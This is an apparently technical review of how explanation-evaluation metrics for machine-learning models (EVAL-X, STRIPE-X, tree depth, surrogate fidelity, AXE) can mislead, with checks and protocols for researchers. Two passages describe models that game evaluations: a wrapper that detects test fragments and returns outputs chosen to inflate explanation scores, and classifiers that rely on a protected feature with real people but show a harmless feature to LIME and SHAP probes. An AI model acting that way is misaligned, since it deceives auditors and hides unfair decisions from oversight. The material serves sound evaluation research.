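Puli and colleagues prove that the best EVAL-X score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. But if the explanation may contain only one coin, the encoding explanation scores highest. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

Their own metric, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant, which they set to 20, times the mutual information between the selection and the label once the values are known. In the example the mutual information is about 0.10, which lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to −2.48. With a large enough constant, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one.

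The results were similar on composite images of cats and dogs, where a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. An encoding explanation that left out the colour scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, and one that always selected the same picture scored −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed their order, giving them −0.87 and −0.61. Puli and colleagues also tested REAL-X, which the 2021 paper had introduced to avoid encoding. When limited to one patch, it selected the same patch as the encoding explanation in every image.

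STRIPE-X relies on two trained models, and errors in either can distort the result. It also applies only to selections of features, so a researcher could use it to check the ten words with the highest SHAP scores, but not the full row of scores that a tree receives. Puli and colleagues leave label leakage to future work.

### High scores for explanations built from the prediction

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to get high EVAL-X scores for explanations that ignore how the model works. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 92.5% accuracy. They counted how often each word appeared in the training reviews of each class. To explain the classifier's label for a new review, they picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label.

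| Words in the explanation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 |

The 2021 paper suggested that encoding would show up as a sharp fall in accuracy from the classifier to the evaluator. Hsia and colleagues defined a sharp fall as 10%. Explanations of ten words passed this test, but only narrowly, given that the result varied by 5.4 points across five versions of the evaluator and the 10% limit was their own choice. Explanations of twenty words or more passed comfortably.

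This result depends partly on how encoding is defined. Hsia and colleagues count any explanation built only from the predicted label as encoding. But words such as "terrible" help predict that a review is negative, so the evaluator correctly rated them as informative. The explanations fail because they aren't faithful, since they would be the same for any classifier that made the same predictions, including one that relied on review length. The accuracy of a score-trained tree doesn't test for this either. Even without leakage, it measures how much the scores reveal about the label, which may have little to do with whether they reflect what the model used.

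Hsia and colleagues also manipulated two popular metrics that use the explained model directly. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the important words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well it holds up when only those words remain. Their wrapper program detected whether an input was a complete review or a test fragment. It left predictions for complete reviews unchanged but returned predictions chosen to improve the scores for fragments. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, which then scored higher than LIME had without the wrapper.

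They regard this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They used a search algorithm to find the word rankings that maximised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. On film reviews, these rankings had a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random scores. The optimised explanations also did well on average on several other metrics, and they found no strong evidence that the explanations exploited quirks of the model.

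The two results are compatible. Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and searched for words whose removal changed its output, so optimising the metric forced them to use the model. Hsia and colleagues changed how the model responded to test fragments. The accuracy of a score-trained tree gives much less protection than Zhou and Shah's metrics, because a perfect result doesn't require the model at all. An explainer could put the number of the true class in one column and zeros in the others, and the tree would classify every abstract correctly. (It could also be shallow, so the depth measures would not expose the trick.)

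### Checks for a score-trained tree

The following checks are in the order in which a researcher would need them. They use the medical abstracts as an example.

1. Explain the network's predicted class for every abstract, and report this choice. Explaining one fixed class for all abstracts also keeps the true labels out of the scores, but the scores then describe only the evidence for or against that class.

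2. Divide the abstracts into three parts. The network trains on one, the tree trains on the scores of another, and the researcher tests both on the last. Any choice of top features must also be made without the test abstracts. With 6,900 abstracts, a split of 60%, 20% and 20% leaves 1,380 for the tree and 1,380 for the test. This is few for 23 classes, and the tree's accuracy will probably fall. But if the tree trains on abstracts that the network has memorised, it learns from unusually confident predictions and then meets less confident ones in the test.

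3. Run the same procedure with control explainers whose results are predictable. Each control should have the same format as the real scores, including the number of columns and the range of values, except where the control requires a change. The table shows what to expect if the network is 49.8% accurate on the test abstracts.

| Control | Expected accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|
| Complete rows of scores, shuffled among abstracts | About 5% |
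| A code for the predicted class | About 49.8% |
| A code for the true class | 100% |

If each column stands for a word, another control shuffles the scores among the words within each abstract. The tree can still detect which words occur, so its accuracy on the shuffled scores shows how much comes from the text alone. Only accuracy above that level counts in favor of SHAP or LIME.

4. Compare the tree's accuracy with the network's on the same test abstracts. With 1,380 abstracts and an accuracy near 50%, chance can move each figure by about 2.6 points in either direction. If the tree is far more accurate than the network, the researcher should look for leaked labels before ranking any methods. If the two are about equally accurate, the researcher should also check how often the tree's answer matches the network's prediction. A tree that nearly always matches it may have done no more than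 recover the prediction, which the code for the predicted class achieves without explaining anything.

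## Testing whether depth reflects the explanation or the way the tree was grown

The depth of a score-trained tree can be misleading even if the tree passes every check for label leakage. If depth measures an explanation method's complexity, it should change only when the explanations change. A researcher can test this by holding the information in the scores fixed and changing something else, such as the layout of the table or the number of documents.

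### The same labels in one column or in 23

An idealised version of the medical abstracts would have 23 equally frequent classes. Two fake explainers could both reveal each document's class perfectly. The first has one column per class, with a 1 in the column for the document's class and a 0 in the others. The second has a single column containing the number of the class, from 1 to 23. Either table can be converted into the other, so they hold the same information.

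The trees look quite different. In the first table, a question can only ask whether a document belongs to one particular class. Each split therefore removes one class, and the tree is a long chain with one leaf at every level and two at the bottom. Its total depth is 22, and its average weighted class depth (AWCD) is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+22+22}{23}=\frac{275}{23}\approx 11.96$$

In the second table, a threshold can divide the classes in half. A balanced tree has nine classes at level 4 and fourteen at level 5. Its total depth is 5, and its AWCD is (9 × 4 + 14 × 5)/23, or about 4.61.

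Whether the algorithm finds the balanced tree depends on the impurity formula. A group of $m$ equally frequent classes has a Gini impurity of $1-1/m$, so the root starts at 22/23. A threshold with $k$ classes on one side leaves a weighted impurity of

$$\frac{k}{23}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)+\frac{23-k}{23}\Big(1-\frac{1}{23-k}\Big)=\frac{21}{23}$$

The $k$ cancels out, so every threshold lowers the Gini impurity by 1/23, and Gini doesn't favor splits near the middle. Entropy does favor them, because splitting one class from the other 22 lowers it by only 0.26 in base 2, while splitting 11 classes from 12 lowers it by almost 1.

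With Gini, the result depends on how the software breaks ties:

| Layout of the scores | How the tree chooses a split | Total depth | AWCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per class | Gini or entropy | 22 | 11.96 |
| One numbered column | Entropy | 5 | 4.61 |
| One numbered column | Gini, lowest threshold wins ties | 22 | 11.96 |
| One numbered column | Gini, random choice among ties | Varies | About 5.47 on average |

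Real classes are not exactly equal in size, and this can make Gini favour the chain. With the class sizes that Ahmed and Alpkoçak report, splitting off the largest class, which has 368 of the 6,900 abstracts, would lower the impurity by about 0.053. Dividing the classes into two halves with the same mix of sizes would lower it by only about 0.044.

Real scores are messier than those in either table, but a word typical of one disease works much like a column for that disease, so long chains are likely if each column stands for a word. It doesn't matter that SHAP and LIME use different scales, because multiplying a column by 1,000 multiplies its thresholds by 1,000 too and leaves the tree's shape unchanged.

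All the trees that Ahmed and Alpkoçak describe for 100 abstracts had a total depth of 22, one less than the number of classes. They don't report the trees' shape, but this depth suggests that each tree was a chain that split off one class at every level. That would require each class to fill a single leaf and all 23 classes to occur among the 100 abstracts, which would happen in about three out of four random draws.

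The AWCDs in that series range from 8.14 to 9.75, below the 11.96 of the ideal chain. The trees could still be chains, because a random sample of 100 abstracts has unequal classes. If the class sizes run from nine abstracts down to one, as they might in a typical draw, and the tree separates the larger classes first, a chain has an AWCD of about 8.8. An irregular tree could also happen to be 22 levels deep, but it would be a notable coincidence if irregular trees reached that same depth for four different sets of features.

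If the trees were chains, their total depth reflected only the number of diseases. Any method whose scores marked the classes one at a time would have had the same total depth of 22, however well or badly it explained the network. The trees for the larger samples can't have been chains of this kind, because their total depth rose with the number of abstracts, and a tree with one leaf per class never needs more than 22 levels.

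### Larger samples grow larger trees

Ahmed and Alpkoçak also conclude that SHAP scales better than LIME as the number of documents grows. Tree depth rose with the number of abstracts for both methods. But trees tend to grow with the amount of training data whatever the inputs are, even when this doesn't improve them.

Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, demonstrated this with 19 datasets and five pruning algorithms. They grew trees on increasing shares of each dataset, in steps of 5%, and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation. They treated accuracy as having stopped rising once it came within 1% of the accuracy of a tree grown on all the data, then checked whether adding more data after that point still made the trees larger.

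The trees kept growing as training data was added, often linearly. Tingfu Chen, a student who summarized the paper, reports the results for the default pruning method of C4.5, a widely used tree algorithm. Accuracy levelled off early in 16 of the 19 datasets, and in all 16 the tree still grew significantly with more data. When Oates and Jensen stopped adding data where accuracy levelled off, the trees were 38% smaller on average and lost less than 0.2% in accuracy.

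A fully grown tree has even less protection. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the tree has only one column of scores to split on. When 100 documents are sorted by score, the label changes from one document to the next about half the time, so the tree needs about 50 leaves to classify them all correctly and must be at least six levels deep. With 1,000 documents, it needs about 500 leaves and at least nine levels. Both trees are right only half the time on new documents.

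Oates and Jensen measured tree size, which doesn't translate directly into depth. A tree of depth $\delta$ can have up to $2^\delta$ leaves (*When does Subagging Work?*, 2024). Doubling the number of leaves adds only one level to a balanced tree but doubles the depth of a chain, so the size effect will be strongest in trees like the chain above.

SHAP and LIME explained the same number of abstracts at each step, so sample size alone can't explain why SHAP's trees were shallower. But sample size does undermine depth as a measure of scalability, because some of the increase in depth would have happened with any scores. The rest may show only that LIME's tree had to isolate more abstracts one by one because it couldn't classify them by a general rule. The mix of abstracts also changed between the last two steps, from the network's test set alone to the full collection.

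Oates and Jensen found a similar problem with ROBUST-C4.5, a method that produces smaller trees by discarding selected training cases. They compared it with discarding the same number of cases at random, and *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* attributes a large part of the method's effect to the smaller training set. A claim about scalability needs the same kind of baseline. At a minimum, the researcher should separate the extra depth that raises accuracy on new abstracts from the extra depth that doesn't.

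### Noisy scores need extra splits

LIME generates its altered copies at random, and KernelSHAP, the usual sampling version of SHAP, draws random subsets of features. Rerunning either method therefore changes its scores a little. Patel (2026) measured this variation in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using a frozen random forest trained on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Both methods explained the same 120 predictions, KernelSHAP with three random seeds and LIME with five.

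Patel tracked the share of each explanation attributed to the person's age. Across repeated runs, this share varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP. The order of the features was also less stable with LIME, where the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP, but the three most important features usually stayed the same.

Patel stresses that KernelSHAP used far more model evaluations than LIME. KernelSHAP tried 1,500 subsets of features, each with 40 background cases, for a total of 60,000 evaluations per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so giving LIME twelve times as many samples should cut its noise by a factor of about 3.5, which would close most of the gap. The result is a fair warning about LIME at common settings, but it doesn't establish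 that LIME is inherently noisier.

Even a little noise can deepen a tree. Suppose a word's score is 0.30 for every abstract in one class and 0.40 for every abstract in another. One question, whether the score is above 0.35, separates the classes. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Of 200 abstracts, about one lands on the wrong side. If the noise is 2.5 times as large, at the lower end of Patel's range, about 32 do. A fully grown tree needs further questions to isolate the misplaced abstracts, so it gets deeper even though the explainer has found the same difference between the classes.

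Noise is a real defect in stability, since a user who runs LIME twice gets two different explanations. However, a researcher can measure stability directly by rerunning the method, whereas depth mixes the noise with everything else that shapes the tree. The noise also depends on how many copies the method uses, so a researcher could change the ranking of two methods just by raising that number.

Noise can have the opposite effect on a pruned tree. If the noise hides a weak pattern, pruning removes the splits that relied on that pattern, and the method with the noisier scores gets the shallower tree.

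Patel also replaced exact ages in the data with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. The forest was the same, and only 0.8% to 5.8% of its predicted classes changed, but KernelSHAP's scores for age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as they did between repeats. LIME's scores for age changed more than they did between repeats in only two of the six versions. The ranking of features barely changed for either method, but a tree splits on the size of the scores, so a routine choice in preparing the data could alter the tree's depth.

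### Greedy search, pruning and the shortest possible tree

*Exploring the Decision Forest* notes that greedy search rarely finds the smallest tree that fits the data. For example, if an abstract belongs to a class when exactly one of two words has a high score, two levels of questions are enough to classify it. But neither word helps predict the class by itself, so a greedy algorithm may start with an irrelevant third word that happens to lower the impurity slightly, and then need at least one more level.

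Optimal trees avoid this. An optimal algorithm searches for the tree that does best on the training data within a size limit, such as the most accurate tree with ten leaves. Finding that tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and until recently researchers could do it only for small datasets. van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, used newer algorithms to compare optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets and on synthetic ones.

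On average, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than the greedy ones, and more data didn't close the gap. Without a depth limit, the greedy trees eventually matched or beat the optimal ones in accuracy, but they remained much larger. The difference in size grew with the training set. A deep greedy tree is therefore poor evidence that the scores are complex, because a much smaller tree may use the same scores equally well.

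Growing a tree greedily inflates its total depth more than its average depth. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and used a greedy algorithm to reconstruct them. The greedy trees' maximum depth was about twice the true depth, but the average number of questions per case, which is what AWCD measures, was very close to the optimum. This is a better reason to prefer AWCD to total depth than the one Ahmed and Alpkoçak offer.

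Averages also make sense because a large tree may send most cases to a few leaves. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* similarly argues that a tree's size is not always a good measure of its complexity. A single odd document can add several levels to the deepest branch, but in a tree for 1,000 documents, moving one document ten levels down raises AWCD by only 0.01.

Pruning is another choice that can decide the ranking. In an invented example, method A's full tree has 23 leaves, and each split lowers the error by 0.041. Method B's full tree has 60 leaves. Its first five splits lower the error by 0.05 each, and the other 54 by 0.012 each. Without pruning, A has the smaller tree. Cost-complexity pruning with a penalty of 0.02 per leaf keeps all 23 of A's leaves and only six of B's, so B now looks simpler. But B's pruned tree makes far more errors, which comparing depth alone would miss.

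Research on optimal trees has had the same difficulty. Papers disagree about whether these trees are more or less accurate than greedy trees. van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the conflict to whether the experimenters limited the depth of the greedy trees. They recommend tuning both methods properly and comparing them on small and large datasets, with and without the same size limit.

### How much a single tree varies

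If two candidate splits near the root are almost equally good, a few documents can decide between them, and the choice affects everything below. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), the resulting trees perform equally well if the training sample is large enough, but can vary greatly on small samples. The depths for 100 abstracts come from a sample with about four documents per disease.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how much data a split needs before a new sample would probably lead to the same choice. They studied surrogate trees, but the reasoning applies to any tree that uses Gini impurity. Let $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ be the estimated impurities after the two best splits, $n$ the number of cases, and $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated variance that determines how much their difference fluctuates. The choice is reliable if

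$$|\hat g_1-\hat g_2|>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of choosing differently next time. The 2 is there because the old sample and the new one both vary. If 1,000 cases leave a 20% risk, the formula implies that about 3,800 are needed to bring it down to 5%.

Zhou and colleagues could get more cases by generating artificial inputs and labelling them with the explained model, but they sometimes needed very large samples to separate two similar splits. A score-trained tree predicts true labels, so a researcher would have to find more labelled abstracts. If two splits tie exactly, as all the thresholds did in the numbered column, no sample size can separate them.

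A tree's structure can change without its depth changing, so depth needs its own check. One approach, listed under "structural stability" in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), is to measure how much size and depth vary during cross-validation. A stable depth doesn't prove that a tree is good. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) reports simulations of trees that predict the time until an event, in which models trained on 100 or 200 cases were more stable but less accurate than models trained on 500. Optimal trees were slightly more stable than greedy ones.

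### A protocol for comparing depths

Both methods should explain the same class for the same abstracts and the same network, and their tables should have the same columns in the same order. If each method selects its own top 200 words, the trees are built from different words, so the researcher should also run the comparison on a common set. The methods should use the same number of model evaluations, or be repeated enough times that another run hardly changes the depth.

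The next step is to compare depth at equal accuracy, because a less accurate tree can be smaller. With 23 equally frequent classes, a tree needs at least 12 leaves to be right half the time and at least 22 to be right 92% of the time. For each method, an evaluator can grow a series of trees with more and more leaves, measure their accuracy on abstracts set aside for this purpose, and record the AWCD of the smallest tree that reaches a target accuracy, such as 50%. If one method never reaches the target, the evaluator should report that and not rank the two methods by depth.

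A bootstrap shows how far the result depends on the particular abstracts. Set the test abstracts aside first, then draw a new training sample from the rest with replacement, grow a tree for each method on that same sample, and record

$$d=\text{AWCD}_{\text{LIME}}-\text{AWCD}_{\text{SHAP}}$$

After 1,000 or more draws, the middle 95% of the values of $d$ form an interval. Patel used 2,000 draws and resampled whole cases, keeping all the runs for each case together. Treating repeated runs as separate cases would make the interval too narrow. To include the explainer's noise, an evaluator can compute several sets of scores for each abstract in advance and use a randomly chosen set in each draw.

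This bootstrap will underestimate the depths for the full dataset because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct abstracts, and fewer distinct abstracts usually mean a shallower tree. The difference in depth between the methods is less affected because both trees use the same sample. Repeating the comparison on random halves of the data, drawn without replacement, would show whether that difference holds.

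The researcher should repeat all this with at least two growing algorithms, one using Gini and one using entropy. An optimal algorithm is a useful third, though van der Linden and colleagues tested only two-class problems. For the medical abstracts, the optimal algorithm could separate each disease from the rest in turn. The depths of these trees would show whether the same explanation method still ranks first, though they would not be comparable with those of a 23-class tree.

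Finally, the comparison needs a threshold for what counts as a real difference, chosen before seeing the results. A depth difference is real if it meets these conditions:

- The 95% interval for $d$ excludes zero with both Gini and entropy, and both favour the same method.
- The average difference is larger than 95% of the differences between two runs of the same explanation method on the same abstracts.
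- The result holds for at least two sample sizes and two accuracy targets.

Suppose SHAP's trees are 1.8 levels shallower with Gini, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.6, and two runs of LIME rarely differ by more than 0.7. If the difference is 0.2 with entropy, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, the advantage fails the first condition, and the researcher should examine how the splits were chosen with Gini before crediting SHAP. The three-level gap that Ahmed and Alpkoçak found can't be tested against these conditions because they report no repeated runs and their two trees differ greatly in accuracy.

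## Rating explanations by how well a second model imitates the first

To build a surrogate tree, a researcher runs the explained model on every training case, replaces the true labels with the model's outputs, and trains a decision tree on the relabeled cases. The researcher then reports the tree's size and its fidelity on held-out test cases.

Both figures measure how well the tree itself explains the model. They can't rank SHAP against LIME, because the procedure doesn't use attribution scores. A newer metric called AXE does use them, but it shares some of the weaknesses of surrogate trees.

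### TREPAN and a baseline for fidelity

Surrogate trees date back to TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik (1996) used in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* to turn neural networks into trees. In an ordinary tree, each split leaves fewer cases for the splits below it. TREPAN compensates by generating artificial cases, which the network labels. It draws each feature's value independently, from that feature's distribution in the training data, and each case must meet the conditions on the path to its node. In the paper's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

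TREPAN expands the most promising node first. A node's priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by one minus the tree's fidelity for those cases. A node that 10% of cases reach with 50% fidelity (priority 0.05) therefore comes before one that 40% reach with 90% fidelity (0.04).

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four datasets. The last column below, which is not one of their results, shows how often two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on a two-class task if their mistakes were unrelated.

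| Task | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Agreement with unrelated mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 71.9 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 84.4 |

On the promoter data, a fidelity of 85.7% is only five points above the baseline in the last column. A realistic baseline would be higher, because two models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard cases. Only fidelity above that realistic baseline is evidence of imitation. A researcher can measure the baseline by growing a tree of the same size on the true labels and checking how often the tree agrees with the model.

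The promoter tree was particularly poor at copying the network's mistakes. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and because there were only two classes, one of the models was right each time. The network was right on 3 percentage points more cases overall, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of cases. The network made mistakes on 9.4% of cases, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60% of those mistakes and would be little help to someone who wants to know why the network fails.

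Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility hard to measure, so they used tree size instead. How TREPAN's trees compare with C4.5's depends on how size is counted, because one node in a TREPAN tree can test several conditions, such as whether at least two of three hold. On the voting data, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.2 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 20.1. Counting each condition separately raises TREPAN's average to 20.8 and leaves C4.5's at 20.1.

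### The metrics in current software

Holistic AI's *Tree Based Metrics*, part of the documentation for a Python library, defines two measures of size. Weighted average depth (WAD) is average weighted class depth under another name. Weighted average explanation size (WAES) works the same way but counts only the non-redundant conditions on the path to each leaf:

$$ \text{WAES}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|C_i|\,l_i^{nr}$$

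Here $n$ is the number of cases, $k$ is the number of leaves, $|C_i|$ is the number of cases in leaf $i$, and $l_i^{nr}$ is the number of non-redundant conditions on the path to that leaf.

Suppose a tree tests whether an applicant's income is above 20,000 and, if so, whether it is above 50,000. Of 100 applicants, 40 stop at the first test, 30 fall between the two thresholds and 30 are above both. The WAD is (40 × 1 + 60 × 2)/100 = 1.6. For the richest 30, the second condition makes the first redundant, so the WAES is (40 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 1)/100 = 1.3. WAES better reflects how much a person has to read to understand one prediction.

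The library also reports the variance of the leaf depths. A high variance is an unreliable sign of overfitting, although Holistic AI treats it as a possible one. The two ideal trees both separate 23 diseases perfectly without overfitting, but the chain has a variance of about 43 and the balanced tree about 0.24. The difference comes from the layout of the table.

The documentation describes these measures for tree-based models in general. For surrogates, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use a tree with three levels and measure its fidelity. They also propose performance degradation, which compares the model's accuracy $P_b$ with the surrogate's accuracy $P_s$:

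$$D=\frac{2(P_b-P_s)}{P_b+P_s}$$

Degradation can't replace fidelity, because a surrogate can be nearly as accurate as the model while making different mistakes. TREPAN's trees for heart disease and gene promoters have almost the same degradation, 0.032 and 0.034, but their fidelities are 94.1% and 85.7%.

Munoz and colleagues write that they want to compare models, not explanation methods. Fixing the number of levels makes sense for that purpose, because a model that a three-level tree imitates well is easier to summarise. But three levels are too few for some tasks. A binary tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so it can predict at most eight of the 23 diseases in the medical abstracts. If a network predicted all 23 equally often, the tree's fidelity could not exceed 35%.

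### Perfect fidelity requires a large tree

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree and explains image classifiers by hiding different segments of a picture. A picture with $d$ segments has $2^d$ altered copies, and a tree with one leaf for every copy has perfect fidelity. Sokol and Flach compare this to extreme overfitting. One of their photographs has eight segments and therefore 256 copies. With 20 segments, a tree could need more than a million leaves to reach perfect fidelity, which would make it a lookup table instead of a summary.

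Sokol and Flach also offer a guarantee that needs only a small tree. They fill each leaf with the classifier's actual output for one copy in that leaf, the one with the fewest hidden segments. Their tree for the dog photograph has two levels and four leaves, so the guarantee covers 4 of the 256 copies. They suggest querying the classifier directly about the rest. A claim of perfect fidelity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs it covers.

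Fidelity rises faster with tree size for some models than for others. If a classifier's output depends on only one segment, a tree with two leaves imitates it perfectly. If the output depends on whether the number of visible segments is odd or even, every tree with seven levels or fewer has a fidelity of 50%, because any leaf that doesn't check every segment contains as many odd copies as even ones. Researchers should therefore compare surrogates at the same size, or report how large each must be to reach the same fidelity.

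A high average fidelity can also hide a leaf where the tree imitates the black box poorly. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that lets users question a decision tree, for example about how an outcome could change. The paper accepts a surrogate tree in place of a black box only if its fidelity is high enough, and it defines fidelity for each leaf as well as for the whole tree. Suppose fidelity is 60% in a leaf with 5% of the cases and averages 96.8% across the remaining cases. Overall fidelity is still 95%, but for people in that leaf, the tree's output differs from the black box's 40% of the time.

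### Equal fidelity from different features

Consider a model that decides on loans. It approves applicants with high incomes unless they have high debts, and it ignores where they live. One surrogate tree asks only about income, and another asks only whether the applicant lives in a wealthy area. Both are tested on the same 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Model | Income tree | Area tree |
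|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt, wealthy area | 35 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High income, low debt, poorer area | 5 | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| High income, high debt, wealthy area | 5 | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| High income, high debt, poorer area | 5 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Low income, poorer area | 50 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each tree disagrees with the model on ten applicants, so both have a fidelity of 90%. They have the same depth and the same number of leaves, but only one uses a feature that the model uses. The area tree does well because income and area go together for 90 of the 100 applicants. An algorithm using Gini impurity would narrowly pick income here (0.160 against 0.179), but it could pick area in another small sample. Growing the tree on many resampled datasets would show that the choice is unstable, but not which feature the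 model uses. Correlated features can also make a high-fidelity surrogate look fair when the model it imitates is not.

Artificial cases can distinguish the two trees. Suppose a fifth of applicants have high debts at every income level, and the researcher draws income, debt and area independently, as TREPAN does at the root. The income tree still has a fidelity of 90%, but the area tree's falls to 52% because area no longer predicts income. However, many of these artificial applicants, such as those with low incomes in wealthy areas, are unlike anyone in the original sample.

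Results on artificial inputs also depend on how the researcher makes those inputs. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every segment except the one LIME ranked highest. The probability was 77% when they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, but 9% when they filled the segments with black. A surrogate that imitated the classifier perfectly on one set of altered images could fail on the other.

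### Fidelity outside the training data

Even when a simple model closely matches a complex one on real inputs, the match may not last when the data change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified copies of small language models that match the originals on familiar data also match them elsewhere. They didn't use decision trees, but the same question applies to them.

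In one experiment, researchers trained networks on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the matching opening bracket, which it does by comparing lists of numbers in a part called the attention layer. The researchers simplified the network by compressing these lists to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it.

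Another simplification restricted the attention layer to one earlier symbol. The simplified network matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than the training data, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. So a simplified model can make the original look either worse or better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap with larger networks trained on Java code, whose simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was words that had appeared earlier in the same function, where simplifying a single component reduced agreement to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket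 comes next. These were still small models, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

A surrogate tree can miss changes in a model's behavior outside the range of the training data, because a tree's output is constant beyond its last threshold. Suppose a loan model rejects any income above 500,000 as a probable typing error, and nobody in the training data earns that much. A surrogate tree would approve these applicants along with everyone else on a high income, and measuring its fidelity on ordinary test data would not reveal the difference. TREPAN's artificial cases wouldn't help much, since they are new combinations of values drawn from the training distribution. A better check is to measure fidelity separately on data from another year or place.

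### Networks trained to have shallow surrogates

Tree regularization changes the explained model so that a small tree can imitate it. During training, the network minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is its usual prediction error, and $D$ is the average depth of a surrogate tree grown on its current outputs. The penalty $\lambda$ sets how much extra error the designer will accept for a shallower tree. Training a network normally requires a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the total. A tree's depth changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the designer trains a second small network to estimate the depth from the weights and uses the gradient of that estimate.

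The method can make a network easier to understand. If the surrogate is shallow and its fidelity is high, a short tree does describe what the network outputs on that data. But depth is weaker evidence once a network has been trained to reduce it. Suppose one network's surrogate has an average depth of 4 and another's has an average depth of 12. The difference is a finding about the networks if nobody trained either one for depth, but if the designer penalised depth in the first, it mostly shows that the penalty worked.

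Training may also lower the measured depth without making the network much simpler. For example, if each leaf of the tree must hold at least 25 cases, the network can treat a group of 20 cases as an exception without adding a level. In a dataset of 1,000 cases, this lowers fidelity by two percentage points. The network could also remain complicated on inputs that don't occur in the training data. An evaluator should therefore measure depth and fidelity together on new data, using a different tree-growing algorithm from the one in the penalty. These measurements wouldn't show whether SHAP or LIME explains the network better, because the penalty doesn't involve either.

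### AXE: predicting the model's output from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a metric that does compare attribution methods. Instead of growing one tree for the whole model, AXE uses a separate nearest-neighbour classifier for each explanation:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores in the explanation, ignoring their signs.
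2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar to the explained case on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the explained case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Compare this prediction with the model's actual output.

The score is the share of cases where the two agree:

$$\text{AXE}_n^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i=m(x_i)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $m(x_i)$ is the model's output for case $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the output predicted from its neighbours. To avoid choosing a single $n$, a researcher can repeat the calculation for every $n$ and use the area under the resulting curve. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a case from its own neighbours. An implementation should do so, because with $k=1$ a case with unique values would otherwise find itself and always match.

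Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with one patient whom a neural network classified as diabetic. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 and LIME 0.6. Each neighbour counts for 0.2, so the gap comes from two people. Ranking the two methods would require many patients.

The main test by Rawal and colleagues used models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models base their decisions about real people on a protected feature, sex or race, but for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, they use a harmless "foil" feature instead. Rawal and colleagues wrote some explanations that correctly named the protected feature and others that named a foil. They then compared AXE with two metrics that measure how much the model's output changes after altering features. PGI alters the important features, and PGU alters the unimportant ones.

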